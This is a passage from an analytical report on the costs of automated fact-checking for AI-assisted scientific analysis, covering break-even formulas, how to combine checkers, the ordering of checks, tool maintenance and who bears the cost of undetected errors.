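The strict checker finds 38 more errors and takes 36 more hours of review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an undetected error costs. As before, N is the number of claims, π the share that is wrong, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. If c is the price of checking one claim automatically, r the price of reviewing one flag and L the loss from one undetected error, the total cost is

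$$C = N\Big[c + r\big(d\pi + f(1-\pi)\big) + L\,\pi(1-d)\Big]$$

This assumes that the reviewer recognises and corrects every error that the software flags. Setting the costs of the two checkers equal gives the loss at which the strict one starts to pay:

$$L^{*} = r\left[1 + \frac{f_2-f_1}{d_2-d_1}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right] + \frac{c_2-c_1}{\pi\,(d_2-d_1)}$$

where 1 stands for the lenient checker and 2 for the strict one. If the automatic checks cost about the same, the last term disappears and L* is 11.4 times the cost of reviewing a flag, or 57 minutes of work. The same calculation shows when it pays to use no checker at all, or to have a person check every claim.

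| Loss from an undetected error | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Under 13 minutes of work | No checking |
| 13 to 57 minutes | Lenient checker |
| 57 minutes to 4.4 hours | Strict checker |
| Over 4.4 hours | A person checks all 1,000 claims |

Checking everything by hand takes 83 hours. For a pooled estimate that doctors may rely on, catching an error could easily be worth more than 4.4 hours of work, so neither checker would be good enough by itself.

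These limits depend on the assumptions. If only 2% of the claims are wrong, the strict checker raises nearly as many flags but finds fewer errors, so it becomes worthwhile only when catching an error saves at least 4.8 hours, instead of 57 minutes. If 10% of the claims are wrong, as originally assumed, but reviewers recognise only 70% of the errors they are shown, the threshold rises from 57 to 82 minutes.

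The two checkers performed about equally when Goo and colleagues set them to the same detection rate, so a group using either one mainly has to choose how strict to make it. The same formula applies to that choice, but the group should use rates measured on its own claims because the SciFact rates may not hold for them.

At 2026 prices, automatic checking seems to cost much less than human review. Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students $35 an hour to check sentences. At that rate, reviewing the flags costs $420 with the lenient checker and about $1,690 with the strict one. Skepthical, a reviewing system that combines several models, cost $2.41 per astrophysics paper. If the 1,000 claims came from 25 summaries and each summary cost as much to check as a paper, the total would be about $60. The difference would be larger with expert reviewers, whose time costs more than students'. None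 of these studies measured the loss from an undetected error, L, so a group has to estimate it itself.

### When any check objects, or only when all do

A group that runs both checkers can review a claim when either one flags it, or only when both do. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the results for the same 1,000 claims are as follows.

| Rule | Flags | Review time | Wrong claims missed |
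|---|---|---|---|
| Either checker flags | 624 | 52 hours | 4 |
| Both checkers flag | 98 | 8 hours | 50 |

If the group reviews every claim that either checker flags, it misses half as many wrong claims as with the strict checker alone, but the review takes four more hours. If it reviews only the claims that both checkers flag, false alarms fall to 49, but it misses half of the wrong claims.

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) at the software company FlowX.AI apply the first rule to a whole system. They argue that the share of errors that escape is the product of the shares each layer misses, which here would be 0.46 × 0.08, or 3.7%. This holds only if the layers miss errors independently, and checkers often miss the same ones. If the strict checker catches everything the lenient one does, adding the lenient one gains nothing and eight errors still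 escape. The performance figures in their worked example are illustrative, so they don't show how independent the layers are.

Their design includes one check that should make different errors from a language model. For each extracted value, ordinary software searches the source document for the number and tests whether it appears near the expected label. The 2 that the model entered for trial 137 appears in the trial report, so a search for the number alone would pass it. A search for 2 near "standard deviation" or "SD" would probably flag it, because the report gives that number as a standard error. The check takes almost no compute, but it fails when the label is far from the value, as it often is in a large table.

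The rule can also vary by check. If a DOI doesn't resolve at doi.org or a water balance doesn't add up, the software can stop the work on that evidence alone. A model's assessment that a conclusion seems too strong is less reliable, so a group might wait for a second objection before stopping. CMIP-Forge similarly blocks some kinds of code and only warns about others.

### Order and delay

If one flag is enough to send a claim to a person, the software can stop checking that claim at the first flag. Suppose one check costs c₁ per claim and flags a share q₁, while another costs c₂ and flags q₂. Running them in that order costs

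$$c_1 + (1-q_1)\,c_2$$

per claim if the flags are independent. This is cheaper than the reverse order whenever c₁/q₁ is smaller than c₂/q₂, so the check with the lowest cost per flag should go first.

Running the cheaper check first often saves little. Suppose a database lookup costs 0.01 cents per claim and flags 4% of claims, while a model costs one cent per claim and flags 14%. Running the lookup first costs an average of 0.97 cents per claim, compared with 1.01 cents if the model runs first, because 96% of claims pass the lookup and still go to the model.

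SafeShield's input check saved much more time, cutting the average response from 4,008 milliseconds to 297. But all 400 requests in that test were harmful, and the check stopped most of them before the model wrote anything. In a laboratory, nearly every request is legitimate and goes through the whole process. One harmless question in SafeShield's log took 917 milliseconds.

A first check that uses little compute saves more if it can clear items as well as flag them. The reference checker described earlier settled most references with database lookups and sent only about a fifth to a language model. But an item wrongly cleared by the first check never reaches the better one. A group can measure how often this happens by sending a random sample of cleared items through every check.

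Limits on repeated tool calls also save time. In one run that Kuznetsov and colleagues examined, 35% of an agent's tool calls were duplicates or identical retries of failed calls.

Human review causes most of the delay. One person would need six working days to review the strict checker's 578 flags. If people also had to approve each intermediate step, the agent would spend most of its time waiting. Kuznetsov and colleagues would let routine steps run automatically, but would require human approval for the final release and for actions that are expensive, change a system or have legal consequences.

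### Upkeep

The group must remeasure a checker's error rates whenever its model, its databases or the material changes. If 10% of claims are wrong, the group has to read about 990 claims to collect the 99 labelled errors needed for a 99% target, which is nearly the whole batch of 1,000. Calibration is therefore worthwhile only if the group processes many batches before the next change.

Validated tools need maintenance too. Zhou, Qian and Leung warn that if a climate model's developers rename a variable or change a file format, a tool may keep running but return wrong results. They recommend tying each version of the tools to a version of the climate model and rerunning cases with known answers after every update.

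Such a test would have exposed a fault in one of the systems that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe. Its data used longitudes from 0 to 360°, but the software used negative numbers for places west of Greenwich. For about fourteen months, questions about the Western Hemisphere returned plausible temperatures from near the prime meridian. Looking up one American city with a well-known climate might have revealed the mistake.

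A group that already has good scripts may need little initial work to turn them into tools. Zhou, Qian and Leung estimate that registering an existing script takes 10 to 15 lines of description. But their 24 tools contain about 5,000 lines of code, and they do not report how many hours experts spent writing and validating it.

### Who pays

The laboratory spends its own time on checking, but much of the loss from an undetected error falls on others. Suppose each undetected error wastes 30 minutes of the blood-pressure group's time and ten hours of later readers' time in total. If the group considered only its own loss, it would choose the lenient checker and miss 46 errors. If it counted everyone's loss, it would check all 1,000 claims by hand, which would take 71 more hours and save about 480.

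Data providers face the same problem. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a survey of 4,041 papers describing data sets, in which 8% stated the limits on generalising from the data and fewer than 1% stated how the data would be maintained. Users have to fill such gaps themselves. CMIP-Forge's developers had a language model rewrite 1,768 short descriptions of climate variables, experiments and models so that an agent could search them. Other teams building such agents may each have to repeat this work, although the archive could do it once for all of them.

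Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend long-term funding for this work, because the upkeep continues after project grants end. They also recommend formal citations for the people who do it. Some large data providers already pay for quality control as a regular service. Better descriptions would save archives some of the time they spend answering the same questions repeatedly. Kuznetsov and colleagues also want journals to require the provenance record and validation report for any analysis that an agent ran. This would help reviewers but would add to the laboratory's costs unless a funder covered them.
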